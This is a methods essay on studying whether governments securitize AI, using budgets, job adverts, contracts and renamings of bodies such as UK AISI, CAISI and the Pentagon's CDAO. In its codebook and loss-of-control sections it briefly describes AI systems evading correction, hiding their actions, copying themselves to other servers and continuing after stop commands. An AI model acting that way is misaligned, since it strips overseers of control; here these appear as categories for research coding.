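# Tracing the securitization of AI through budgets, staffing, procurement and organizational records

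## What securitization means, and why records matter as well as speech

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people and institutions come to treat an issue as a matter of security, through what they say, what they do, or both. It is unrelated to securitization in finance, which means bundling loans into tradable assets. Scholars have used the concept to study migration, terrorism, climate change and cyberattacks, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI).

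Governments now test AI models, pay for research, and write standards and guidance to address harms from AI. Officials can treat this work as consumer protection, science policy or national security, and the choice affects whom they hire, who sees the test results and which harms get attention. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much of this work. Its American counterpart is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. That unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026. Each body opened as an "AI Safety Institute" and was later renamed.

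Most studies of whether AI has become a security matter rely on speeches, laws and strategies, but governments also produce budgets, job adverts, contracts and organizational charts. Whether these records count as evidence depends on how one defines securitization, and scholars have two main definitions.

### Security as something people say: the Copenhagen School

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the first answer in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is called the Copenhagen School, after the city where Buzan and Wæver worked together. It starts from the speech act, an action performed by saying something. Saying "I promise," for example, makes a promise. In a 1995 essay, Wæver compared saying "security" to placing a bet or naming a ship. On this view, an official who declares something a threat to survival also claims the right to deal with it by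 special means.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarizes how securitization works. A securitizing actor presents something as an existential threat to a referent object, the thing that needs protection, which is traditionally the nation-state. The actor calls for extraordinary measures that go beyond normal politics, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. For example, a president might tell the legislature that foreign hackers could destroy the power grid and ask for authority to search private networks without a warrant.

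The president's speech alone is only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization when the audience accepts its portrayal of a threat, whether or not the threat is real. Under the 1998 book's definition, that acceptance must make an emergency measure possible to justify, but nobody has to adopt one. An issue can therefore be fully securitized, in the Copenhagen sense, without appearing in any budget.

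### Security as something professionals do: the Paris School

Didier Bigo, a French political sociologist, studied police, border and intelligence officials. In a 2002 essay on security and immigration, he argued that migrants had become a security problem largely through daily work such as profiling, keeping databases, scoring risks and exchanging files between agencies. This work had continuous effects, whereas the Copenhagen account looks for exceptional measures. Agencies also had their own reasons to find threats, since they competed for missions and money. Through such routine security practices, agencies treat an issue as a threat whether or not anyone calls it one. The work of Bigo and his colleagues became known as the Paris School.

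Bigo and Anastassia Tsoukala later wrote the term as "(in)securitization" because routines that promise safety also spread unease. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) describe (in)securitization as a process in which actors use risk-management routines to create a space where they can make claims about security and insecurity.

Thierry Balzacq, who worked with Bigo on security practices, focused on the instruments that officials use. According to Spelda and Stritecky's summary of the framework he and four colleagues published in 2010, a security tool has design traits and defining features. It also configures actions, which consist of requirements, procedures and delivery mechanisms, and carries an image of the threat, which shapes what the public authorities then do. For example, a rule might require airlines to send passenger data to the police. The features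 are the fields in the file. The actions are the checks an officer runs on the file, their timing, and what follows from a match. The image is of the traveler as someone to screen. A researcher could reconstruct nearly all of this without a speech, using the form, the manual and the database contract.

### One ministry, two verdicts

Imagine a Ministry of Digital Affairs with an AI office of 40 people. In January the office publishes all its findings on the models it tests, and most of its staff come from universities and consumer agencies. Over the year, with no announcement, 15 of the 40 posts begin to require a security clearance. The office starts sending its results to the intelligence service two weeks before anyone else sees them. It lets a €3 million grant program on discriminatory algorithms lapse and signs a €3 million contract to test whether models can help with cyberattacks.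 The minister gives eleven speeches on AI that year, all about economic growth, and parliament passes no emergency law.

Scholars of the Copenhagen School would conclude that nobody securitized AI in that ministry that year, because no one declared a threat for an audience to accept. But Paris School scholars would say the office did securitize AI, by changing who works there, who reads the results first and what the money buys.

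In a second version of the example, the minister tells parliament in March that AI threatens the nation's survival, and parliament votes by a wide margin to support whatever steps she thinks necessary. She takes none, and the office's posts, contracts and reporting lines are the same in December as in January. The securitization has succeeded by the 1998 book's test, but a Paris School researcher who went through the office's files would find nothing unusual that year.

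The two readers agree on every fact, so more facts of the same kind will not settle their dispute. They do need different evidence, though, and a researcher who collects only speeches has in effect chosen the Copenhagen answer before starting. Records also need interpretation. The clearances in the first version might have been introduced because testers handle companies' trade secrets, a concern about confidentiality that has little to do with threats.

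### The AI case: three changes of name

The best-known evidence that governments have securitized AI is a set of new names.

- February 2025: the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and then promised that AI systems would meet "our national security standards".
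- Autumn 2026: CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, was using the new name by October 12, and on November 8 the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), wrote that the center had carried the old one "until recently". NIST still has the name CAISI on older items in its news list, so a search for one name misses records under the other.

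Only the British change put the word "security" into a title. The first American change removed "safety", and FedScoop's reporter judged that the body's primary role stayed more or less the same. The second followed an executive order of late September 2026, in which President Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order's stated reason, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), is that official terms should reflect the technology's powers and its "limitless opportunities". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the new term for now covers exactly the technologies that federal statute already defines as AI. It is hard to find a securitizing move in any of this, since the quoted reason includes no mention of a threat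 and no request for exceptional powers.

The center's duties include security work that its title does not suggest. NIST's page for the renamed body, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security, including those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also lists assessments of adversaries' systems and joint work with the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community. In the autumn of 2026 the center issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the center wrote them with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The practices draw on an existing framework for handling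 cyber incidents. The title alone would place the center under innovation policy, but a Paris reader would class it as a security body because of its partners and the borrowed routine. UK AISI presents the reverse problem, because its title refers to security but only its records can show how far its work changed.

### What researchers have studied so far

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied speech, using twenty-five texts on AI in the United States from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", then sorted the texts by kind of argument, using a scheme from Rhinard and colleagues. Threat-based securitization is about direct harm, usually from a named enemy, and is used to justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based securitization is about conditions that could lead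 to harm, and the remedy is precaution and safety margins. They classed two of the texts as ordinary politics, in which people weigh the issue against other goods.

In government texts, the type of argument varied with the type of body. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times, and "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes in its report, compared with 1.60% in President Biden's 2023 executive order. "Regulation" made up 3.34% of the codes in the commission's report and 20.32% in the order. Most of the scientists and technical groups presented humanity as a whole as what needed protection, which scholars call macrosecuritization.

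Some of the gap between the government texts comes from their subject matter. The highest share of "militarization", 43.7%, belongs to a Congressional Research Service briefing entitled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and a briefing on that subject will mention armies even if its tone is calm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also asked whether the party in power explains the pattern, since the threat-based texts come mostly from Trump's first term, but they had too few references to compare and left the question open. They mostly reason about what consequences might follow, and their 25 texts cannot show whether any agency changed its hiring or spending.

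Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class that as normal politics, because drug makers and the aviation industry have similar duties. A reporting rule, even one about dangerous capabilities, is therefore weak evidence of securitization.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts of 2023 to 2025 from the European Union, the United States and China. The corpus includes laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive instruments such as Biden's order, and strategic frameworks such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative; their description of it gives no number of documents. They built a network of words for each jurisdiction. A window of fifteen words slides along the text, and two words that share windows more often than chance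 would predict get a link. The measure is normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two words appear together as often as expected by chance. If two words each appear in 10% of windows and appear together in 5%, the score is about 0.54.

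The closest neighbor of "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383), and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242), where *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different objects: a product to be certified in the EU, a system to be tuned in the United States, and a piece of social infrastructure to be stabilized in China.

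The three results are not equally well supported. Each occurrence of a word falls into fifteen successive windows, so dividing the window counts in the paper's tables by 15 gives the number of occurrences. In the EU texts, "health" shares 715 windows with "safety", which is ample evidence. In the American texts, "robustness" and the runner-up, "reliability", each appear in only 15 windows, or one occurrence, so the finding that American officials understand safety as engineering robustness may rest on a single sentence.

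Even a flawless network of this kind would leave out what officials do. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record an ideal, that enforcement may depart from it, and that fieldwork would have to show whether the differences persist in daily administrative routines. Their method also pools three years into one network per jurisdiction, which hides change over time. Biden's order, one of their American examples, lost its force in January 2025.

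Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation*, deliberately uses the term more loosely, to mean the degree to which people understand an object, and potentially govern it, as relevant to security rather than as a matter of, for example, individual rights or economic gain. Mügge argues that security agencies now use regulation, and regulators now pursue security aims, in fields where commercial motives used to dominate. The essay was written while EU legislators were still debating the AI Act, and their dispute over whether to ban remote biometric identification outright to protect privacy, or make exceptions for the police, illustrates the claim. Because AI has so many uses, a rule of "in case of doubt, securitize" could cover a very wide range of products. The essay illustrates this process but does not measure it. Still, a definition by degree suits records such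 as budgets, which can shift partway toward security, whereas a speech act either succeeds or fails.

Spelda and Stritecky apply the Paris account to companies that build language models, and examine two of their tools, alignment and red teaming. In the most common form of alignment, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer uses its scores to train the first. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful answers. Spelda and Stritecky argue that neither tool can guarantee safety, because the rankings are incomplete and the tests cover only a small fraction of what users might type. They see the routine of aligning, testing and announcing as filling the gap between what the tools can do and the assurance the public wants. Biden's order then gave red teaming an official role, which they read as a case of company practice reshaping public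 policy. They also raise a friendlier reading, that companies and government had simply cooperated well. Their evidence cannot settle which reading is right, because it consists of published research and company statements, not observation of the daily work that the theory is about.

None of these four studies takes a government's budgets, staffing or contracts as its data.

### The objection that practices need language

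Many scholars doubt that such data could stand on their own. Suppose a budget contains the line "AI security testing, £4 million". We can't learn anything about securitization from the figure until we know what "security" covers there. It could mean protecting servers from hackers or testing whether a model helps to make a pathogen, and we can find out which only from what people say or write about it. Job titles have the same problem, and it may be serious in AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is about military uses of AI and the lowering of safety standards, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers and safety organizations have given "safety", "safety cases" and "red-teaming" meanings far from those used in safety engineering. If they are right, two adverts for a red teamer may describe quite different jobs.

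I think the objection is correct as far as it goes.

The objection is correct but incomplete, because the dependence is mutual. Spelda and Stritecky find that companies' lofty statements about safety are also hard to interpret without looking at the practices behind them.

Records are also texts, but people write them to run an organization rather than to persuade the public. An official writes a job advert to fill a post, a contract to bind a supplier, and an organization chart to show staff whom they answer to. If the advert describes the job wrongly, the wrong people apply, whereas a minister who calls AI a threat in a speech runs no such risk. Researchers still have to interpret the wording of records, but officials chose that wording for readers who had to act on it.

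This holds better for some records than for others. Agencies write budget requests to win money from legislators, and NIST publishes its list of the center's duties. Leaders can also order agencies to change the wording of their records. Trump's order of September 2026 applies to official communications and other non-statutory documents, and ExecutiveGov's report already refers to a "Super Intelligence Security Center" at the National Security Agency and an "SI Consortium" at NIST. These names do not show whether the work has changed. The sum in a contract, the number of posts and the office that receives a report are better evidence, because renaming alone does not change them.

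## Deciding what to look for before opening the records

An AI testing body produces enough records to support almost any account of it. Researchers tend to notice the ones that fit their expectations, such as a job that requires a security clearance if they expect securitization, or a grant for fairness research if they don't. They therefore need to decide before opening the records what to follow, which dates to compare, how to sort the records, and which findings would show that they were wrong to suspect securitization. They can post a dated plan on a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, so that readers can check whether they changed it after seeing the records.

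### What to follow, and between which dates

A study can follow a body, a task or a program. A body is the easiest to follow because its name appears on its budget lines, job adverts and organization charts, but governments move work between bodies. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI systems count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Someone who read only CAISI's files could easily miss the NSA's role.

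A researcher who followed a task instead, such as testing whether models help with cyberattacks, would find the NSA's work but would have to estimate its costs, since budgets seldom list a single task separately. Programs have clearer boundaries than tasks. Maven, the software the US military uses for command and intelligence, kept its name when the Pentagon reorganized the offices around it. But following a program misses related work done outside it. For most studies it makes sense to collect records by body, code them by task, and add another body whenever the task moves there.

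Comparison dates should come from events outside the records, such as a change of name, a new law or an election. A researcher who picks the year in which spending jumped is bound to find a jump. For the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* provides two useful dates. Biden signed his AI order on October 30, 2023, and some of the tasks in Trump's order of June 2026 resemble tasks in it, so a researcher can compare which agencies the two presidents chose for similar work.

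Researchers need at least two dates before the shift to see whether a trend had already begun. Suppose security work took 20% of an office's budget in 2022, 30% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, and the government renamed the office in 2024. If 2023 is the only earlier point, the renaming seems to have brought a rise of ten percentage points. Adding 2022 shows that the share was already rising before the renaming. Budget figures also follow financial years, which run from October to September in the United States and from April to March in Britain. The British renaming of February 2025 therefore fell near the end of a financial year, so most of that year counts as "before".

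### A codebook for AI risk work

A codebook is a set of written rules for assigning records to categories. Here, a record is the smallest item with its own purpose, such as one advert, one contract or one published evaluation. The coder gives each record two codes, one for the harm it deals with and one for whether officials handle that harm as a security matter, judged by the signs listed below.

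Merging the two codes would bias the results toward finding securitization. If every record about cyberattacks counted as "security", an office would seem to securitize AI whenever models got better at hacking, even if it hired only academics and published everything.

| Category | Put a record here if its main concern is | Keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | people using AI to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems | protection of the office's own computers |
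| Chemical and biological misuse | people using AI to make, obtain or spread a harmful chemical, germ or toxin | drug discovery; laboratory accidents |
| Loss of control | an AI system defying its operators or evading correction, with no person directing the harm | plain errors; attacks that a person ordered |
| Bias and other social harms | unfair treatment, loss of privacy, deception, or damage to users' health or livelihoods | harms from foreign models, where the country is the reason for concern |
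| Assessment of foreign models | a model chosen because of its developer's country | tests that include a foreign model among several |
| Standards and adoption | general rules, measurement methods or help in using AI, with no single harm in view | guidance on one harm, which goes with that harm |

A record that fits two rows belongs in the one that accounts for most of its money or staff time. If that is unclear, it belongs in the row for the duty listed first in the record. The exception is a record about a model chosen for its developer's country, which always belongs under foreign models, with the other harm noted beside it. Records that fit no row stay uncoded, and if there are many of them, the rules need work.

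Coders also need examples. For social harms, they can use discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, taken from Biden's 2023 order, which is on govinfo. Researchers can also use the order as a baseline for comparison with later mandates.

The duties listed on NIST's page for the renamed center offer a quick test of the rules. Writing guidelines and voluntary standards belongs under standards and adoption, as does resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks are split between the two misuse rows. Two duties concern foreign models, and one example of the resulting work is the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Working with the Intelligence Community is a way of handling the work, so it belongs in the second code and not in any row. No duty mentions bias or names loss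 of control, but the center's ten practices for AI agents are about loss of control, which shows that a list of duties can lag behind the work.

The trial also exposes a weakness, because one row can hold two different kinds of duty. The duties on foreign models include tracking how widely people adopt them, which is a question about markets, and looking for hidden backdoors, which means treating the model as a possible weapon. Both go in the same row, so only the second code can separate the two.

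*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, scoring a policy on five attributes at once and separating "safety & security" from "national security". That suits a long bill with many aims, but a £3 million contract has to go in one row, or the totals will exceed the money spent. Carvão and colleagues also argue that every such framework involves value choices, which its makers should make visible. One choice here is to give cyberattacks their own row while lost jobs and discrimination share one, which a labor economist would probably split.

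### Why loss of control is hard to place

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection from accidents and "security" to mean protection from people who intend harm. Chemical misuse is a security problem in this sense because someone intends the harm, whereas the harm from a biased hiring tool is usually unintended.

Loss of control resembles an accident because nobody intends the harm and something went wrong in training. But the system may look for gaps in its restrictions or hide what it is doing, as an intruder would. Staff then use the measures they would use against an intruder, such as isolation, monitoring and incident response. CAISI and its partners, for example, based their practices for such cases on a framework for cyber incidents.

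Two coders could read the same job advert for testing whether a model will copy itself to another server without permission, and interpret that behavior differently. A coder trained in safety engineering would see a fault in the model, while one from network defense would see a break-in.

Responses to the same serious harm can be exceptional or routine, so the seriousness of the harm also doesn't show whether a response is securitization. Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague have proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which some politicians and industry leaders fear could escape control and end humanity. The penalty would match the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The ban would be an exceptional measure against an alleged threat to survival, as in the Copenhagen account of securitization. An engineer fixing a model that keeps running after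 a stop command is working on the same harm but may be doing nothing exceptional.

Loss of control therefore needs its own row, and any total that combines rows should be reported with and without it. Suppose that of 100 adverts before a shift, 30 concern cyber, chemical or biological misuse and 10 concern loss of control. After the shift, the figures are 32 and 28. The combined share for "security topics" rises from 40% to 60%, but 18 of those 20 percentage points come from loss of control. Without it, the share rises only from 30% to 32%.

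### Signs of securitization, and what else could cause them

Four signs suggest that officials have begun to handle AI as a security matter.

- **Money moves to security bodies.** The figure to track is the share of AI risk spending that goes to military, intelligence, police and cyber-defense agencies. The sum alone can rise just because everything did.
- **Posts require security clearances.** Only checks beyond those that every employee of the department undergoes should count.
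- **Outputs become classified.** The measure is the share of finished evaluations that the body publishes in full. On NIST's list, the national-security tests that the center leads are the unclassified ones, so a researcher would have to look for classified ones elsewhere.
- **Security officials take charge.** The NSA director's power over "covered frontier models" is an example. Trump also formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, and according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the Director of National Intelligence leads it. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition agency, so security officials are in charge but not alone.

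Each of these can have an ordinary cause, so the plan should include at least five rival explanations and name a finding that would favor each one.

| Rival explanation | What it looks like in the records | What would favor it over securitization |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | "Security" appears in titles and documents | The same people do the same work for the same readers |
| General growth | Spending on security work rises | Other work grows as fast, so the shares hold steady |
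| Budget cuts | Work on bias or standards disappears | Security work shrinks in proportion |
| New model capabilities | Tests for cyber or biological misuse multiply | The rise follows the release of more capable models, and the results stay public |
| Changed political priorities | A new government drops work on bias | It drops similar work in housing and health, where nobody alleges a threat |

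An episode at the Pentagon shows why researchers have to list what they are looking for before they start reading. In its plans for fiscal 2026, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) eliminated its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million for fiscal 2024. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* reports that an official attributed the cut to efficiency. The directorate also disappeared from the office's website.

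In November 2026, after the office had changed its name, nearly all its other posts also disappeared from the site. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found only two officials on the leadership page and received no updated chart from the Pentagon's spokespeople. Secrecy may explain this, but an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior roles were empty, and the office was redesigning its website at the time. A researcher who has listed "posts vanish from the website" as a sign of secrecy would code the two episodes the same way and would be wrong about at least the first.

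New capabilities are the hardest rival explanation to separate from securitization, because a capability can be real and officials can still securitize it. The second code helps to separate them. If models have become better at finding software flaws, any competent testing body will run more cyber tests, whatever its outlook. But the capability alone does not explain why the body sends its results to an intelligence agency first, or why it stops publishing them. There may still be a practical reason for secrecy, such as giving a company time to repair a flaw, and in that case publication should follow the repair.

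Politics raises a similar difficulty, since a new government may prioritize security. Comparing AI with other subjects is useful here. If ministers cut research on discrimination everywhere, its disappearance from the AI budget is poor evidence of a change specific to AI.

The plan should include numerical thresholds, because a promise to "consider alternatives" rules nothing out. For an office like the invented ministry's, the researcher might decide to conclude that the office did not securitize AI if, over two years, the share of posts needing a clearance rose by less than ten percentage points, the share of results published in full did not fall, and the security bodies' share of the money moved by less than five percentage points. Another researcher could defend different thresholds, but these are useful because the researcher chose them before knowing the answer. The plan should also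 set out what to conclude from a mixed result, which is likely because hiring and spending rarely change at the same speed.

### Checking that two coders agree

A decision rule works only if two people who apply it separately reach the same result. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has one editor write a summary and a second review it, although its entry for Biden's order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, is still marked as awaiting the second editor's review. Such a review catches mistakes but can't measure agreement, because the reviewer has already seen the first person's answer. To measure agreement, both coders must work alone, preferably on copies of the adverts with the dates removed, so that neither knows which ones come from after the suspected shift.

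Suppose two coders read 100 invented job adverts and decide whether each describes security work.

| | Second coder: security | Second coder: not security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: security** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **First coder: not security** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 adverts, so observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by luck. The first coder says "security" half the time and the second 45% of the time, so if they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "security" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the adverts and neither would for 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.50. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far the coders got beyond chance:

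$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.70$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The coders achieved 70% of the agreement possible beyond chance. That counts as "substantial" on the scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, though they admitted that their cut-off points were arbitrary.

The figure measures agreement between the coders, so it does not show that 70% of the codes are correct. If every employee of the department needs a clearance and both coders treat clearances as a sign of security work, they will agree perfectly but miscode the employees who do other work.

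The 15 disputed adverts are more useful than the figure. The first coder found 50 security jobs and the second found 45, so if each coder handled a different year, a study could report a five-point change that came entirely from the coders. The coders should go through the disputed adverts, find the rule they read differently, rewrite it, and test the new wording on adverts neither has seen.

Kappa also depends on how common the category is. In an earlier year, both coders might say "security" for 5 adverts, the first alone for 10, the second alone for 5, and neither for 80. They would again agree on 85 out of 100. But expected agreement would be 0.78, because both coders label most adverts "not security", and kappa would drop to about 0.32. A study of securitization will often start from a year like this, so it should report the full table for each period.

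Some researchers will want to use a language model as one of the coders. Carvão and colleagues warn that commercial models' outputs vary with the prompt and the model, and that their built-in value judgments are rarely visible. Researchers who use one should keep the prompt and model version fixed and compare a sample of its coding with that of human coders.

### One body, several names

Careful coding can't make up for records that the search misses, so the search terms should include both the old and new official names for AI. Trump's Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, published on the White House website as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), concerns the term "Super Intelligence". The full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, also replaces "AI" with "SI" and covers correspondence, public communications,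 websites, reports and policy documents, among others. Agencies don't have to alter earlier regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents, so older records keep the old term while new records use the new one.

Suppose an agency published 120 notices a month containing "artificial intelligence" before the order. Two months later, 40 notices contain that term and another 85 contain only "super intelligence", so the total has risen to 125. Searching only for the old term would suggest that the agency had abandoned the subject, while searching only for the new one would show a boom that started from nothing in October 2026. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a document that never mentions artificial intelligence may use the new term instead.

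The change is also happening unevenly. The Marine Corps gave its instruction on October 23, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, and the Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging systems inside an attack submarine. Vincent writes that the order covers job titles, but its text does not list them, so job adverts may use either term for some time. Officials also have a reason to go further than the order requires. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), Trump posted on October 8 that the White House regards people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY".

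Searching for both terms solves most of this, though it produces some false hits. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, so a search can return a bill to ban such a system alongside a tender for office software. The abbreviation "SI" is worse, particularly at NIST, the American measurement agency, where it has meant the International System of Units for decades. Automatic tools can also misclassify records because of text that readers don't see. On the White House's page for the order, the hidden description meant for search engines contained a 2025 proclamation about adopting children, and a program looking for "adoption" might well file that text under standards and adoption.

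Offices change names too, so researchers need a name crosswalk, a table that links every name a body has had to one identifier, with dates. On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon announced that its CDAO was now the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which closely follows the department's release, reports that existing programs, tenders and partnerships would continue without interruption. In the release, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of "decisive military superiority across every domain". This language is less striking than it would be from a standards body, because the office was already part of the military under its old name.

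| Identifier | Name in the records | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-1 | AI Safety Institute | until February 2025 | |
| UK-1 | AI Security Institute | from February 2025 | renamed |
| US-1 | AI Safety Institute | until June 2025 | |
| US-1 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | renamed |
| US-1 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | from autumn 2026 | renamed |
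| US-2 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | 2022 to November 2026 | formed by merger |
| US-2 | Super Intelligence Office | from November 2026 | renamed |

Each body needs a unique identifier so that the British and American bodies called "AI Safety Institute" aren't confused. The Pentagon's AI and data office, which was formed by a merger, also needs a row for each earlier body. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*, lists these as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, a data platform called Advana and the chief data officer. Without these rows, a large AI office would seem to have been created from scratch in 2022.

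The start date depends on the research question. The Pentagon announced the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in late 2021 and declared it fully operational on June 1, 2022, but did not expect to finish transferring staff and resources until that October. For a study of money, October is the best start date. The table should also include moves within the hierarchy, even when the office keeps its name. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The parent department also needs an entry because the administration calls it the Department of War, but its legal name is still the Department of Defense.

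The new term still has the old statutory definition, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by humans. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. If Congress adopts a broader or narrower one, records that use the same term may cover different technologies, and the crosswalk will need dates for both definitions and names.

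## Reading budgets

Budgets are the first place to look for a shift of money to security bodies, one of the signs in the plan. They also contain short explanations of what officials want the money for, which coders can sort with the codebook. But a budget figure can be the amount requested, authorized, committed or paid, and a researcher who compares different kinds of figures may find a large shift in a year when little changed.

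### From request to outturn

An American agency might request $20 million to test AI models, and Congress might appropriate $15 million. Suppose that by the end of the year the agency has obligated $12 million, which means it has made legally binding commitments, such as contracts. It has paid out $9 million of that, and the other bills will arrive next year. American budget documents call these payments outlays, and British ones call actual spending the outturn. A journalist might report any of the four sums as the agency's AI testing budget.

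The request shows what the executive wants and which reasons it expects legislators to accept, so it is partly speech. An appropriation is closer to what the Copenhagen School means by audience acceptance, at least if officials justified the request by pointing to a threat. Even then, legislators vote on thousands of lines at once and may have no view on this one. Obligations are evidence of practice, because the agency has hired people or signed contracts. Outturn, the money actually spent, is the strongest evidence that work took place, but it is reported last and often as a single figure for a large group of programs.

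In Britain, a spending review sets each department's budget for several years. Every spring the department asks Parliament for the coming year's money in a Main Estimate. It revises the sums in a Supplementary Estimate early the next year and reports what it spent (the outturn) in its annual accounts that summer. The nearest British equivalent to an obligation is a long-term contract that the department can't cancel. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports £21.7 billion of such commitments at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then UK AISI's parent department. That is 34% of the department's allocation from 2025-26 to 2028-29, so a minister could redirect only the rest.

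Spending can also differ greatly from plans. In 2024-25 DSIT underspent its Estimate by £735.5 million, which was about eleven times what it planned to give UK AISI the following year.

### The American case: one line, several budgets

CAISI doesn't have its own row in the spending tables of NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Its money is part of the line for artificial intelligence.

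| NIST's AI line | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $51.0m | $56.0m | $73.0m (requested) |
| Obligations | $38.2m | $70.0m (planned) | $73.0m (planned) |

In 2025 NIST obligated $12.8 million less for AI than Congress had appropriated, and in 2026 it planned to obligate $14.0 million more than the appropriation. Most of the extra $14.0 million is probably money left over from 2025, since NIST can carry unspent funds in this account into the next year. The whole account, which also pays for NIST's other laboratories, entered 2026 with $81.0 million left over. Congress raised the AI appropriation by only $5 million in the year after CAISI got its new name, but planned obligations nearly doubled, so someone who looked only at obligations might overestimate how much NIST's AI work grew.

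NIST has published two figures for what CAISI would receive in 2027. The submission adds $16 million to the center's existing $11 million, for a total of $27 million. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, shows the center's funding growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. Gates runs NIST's budget office, so the higher figure is unlikely to be a careless mistake.

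The two documents seem to calculate the increase for AI from different 2026 figures. The slides put it at $17.0 million, which is the request minus the 2026 appropriation (73.0 − 56.0). The submission first adjusts the 2026 figure for rising pay, health insurance and prices, which brings it to $56.947 million, an amount NIST calls the base. The increase is then $16.053 million (73.0 − 56.947). Adding $11 million to each increase gives totals of $28 million and about $27 million.

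The lower figure is the better one to use for CAISI. The missing $0.947 million covers inflation across the AI line, and CAISI accounts for only a fifth of that line, so its share would be less than $0.2 million. Press reports have also given CAISI a budget of $10 million, which may be rounded or from another year. The $11 million in the submission is safer because no document supports the press figure.

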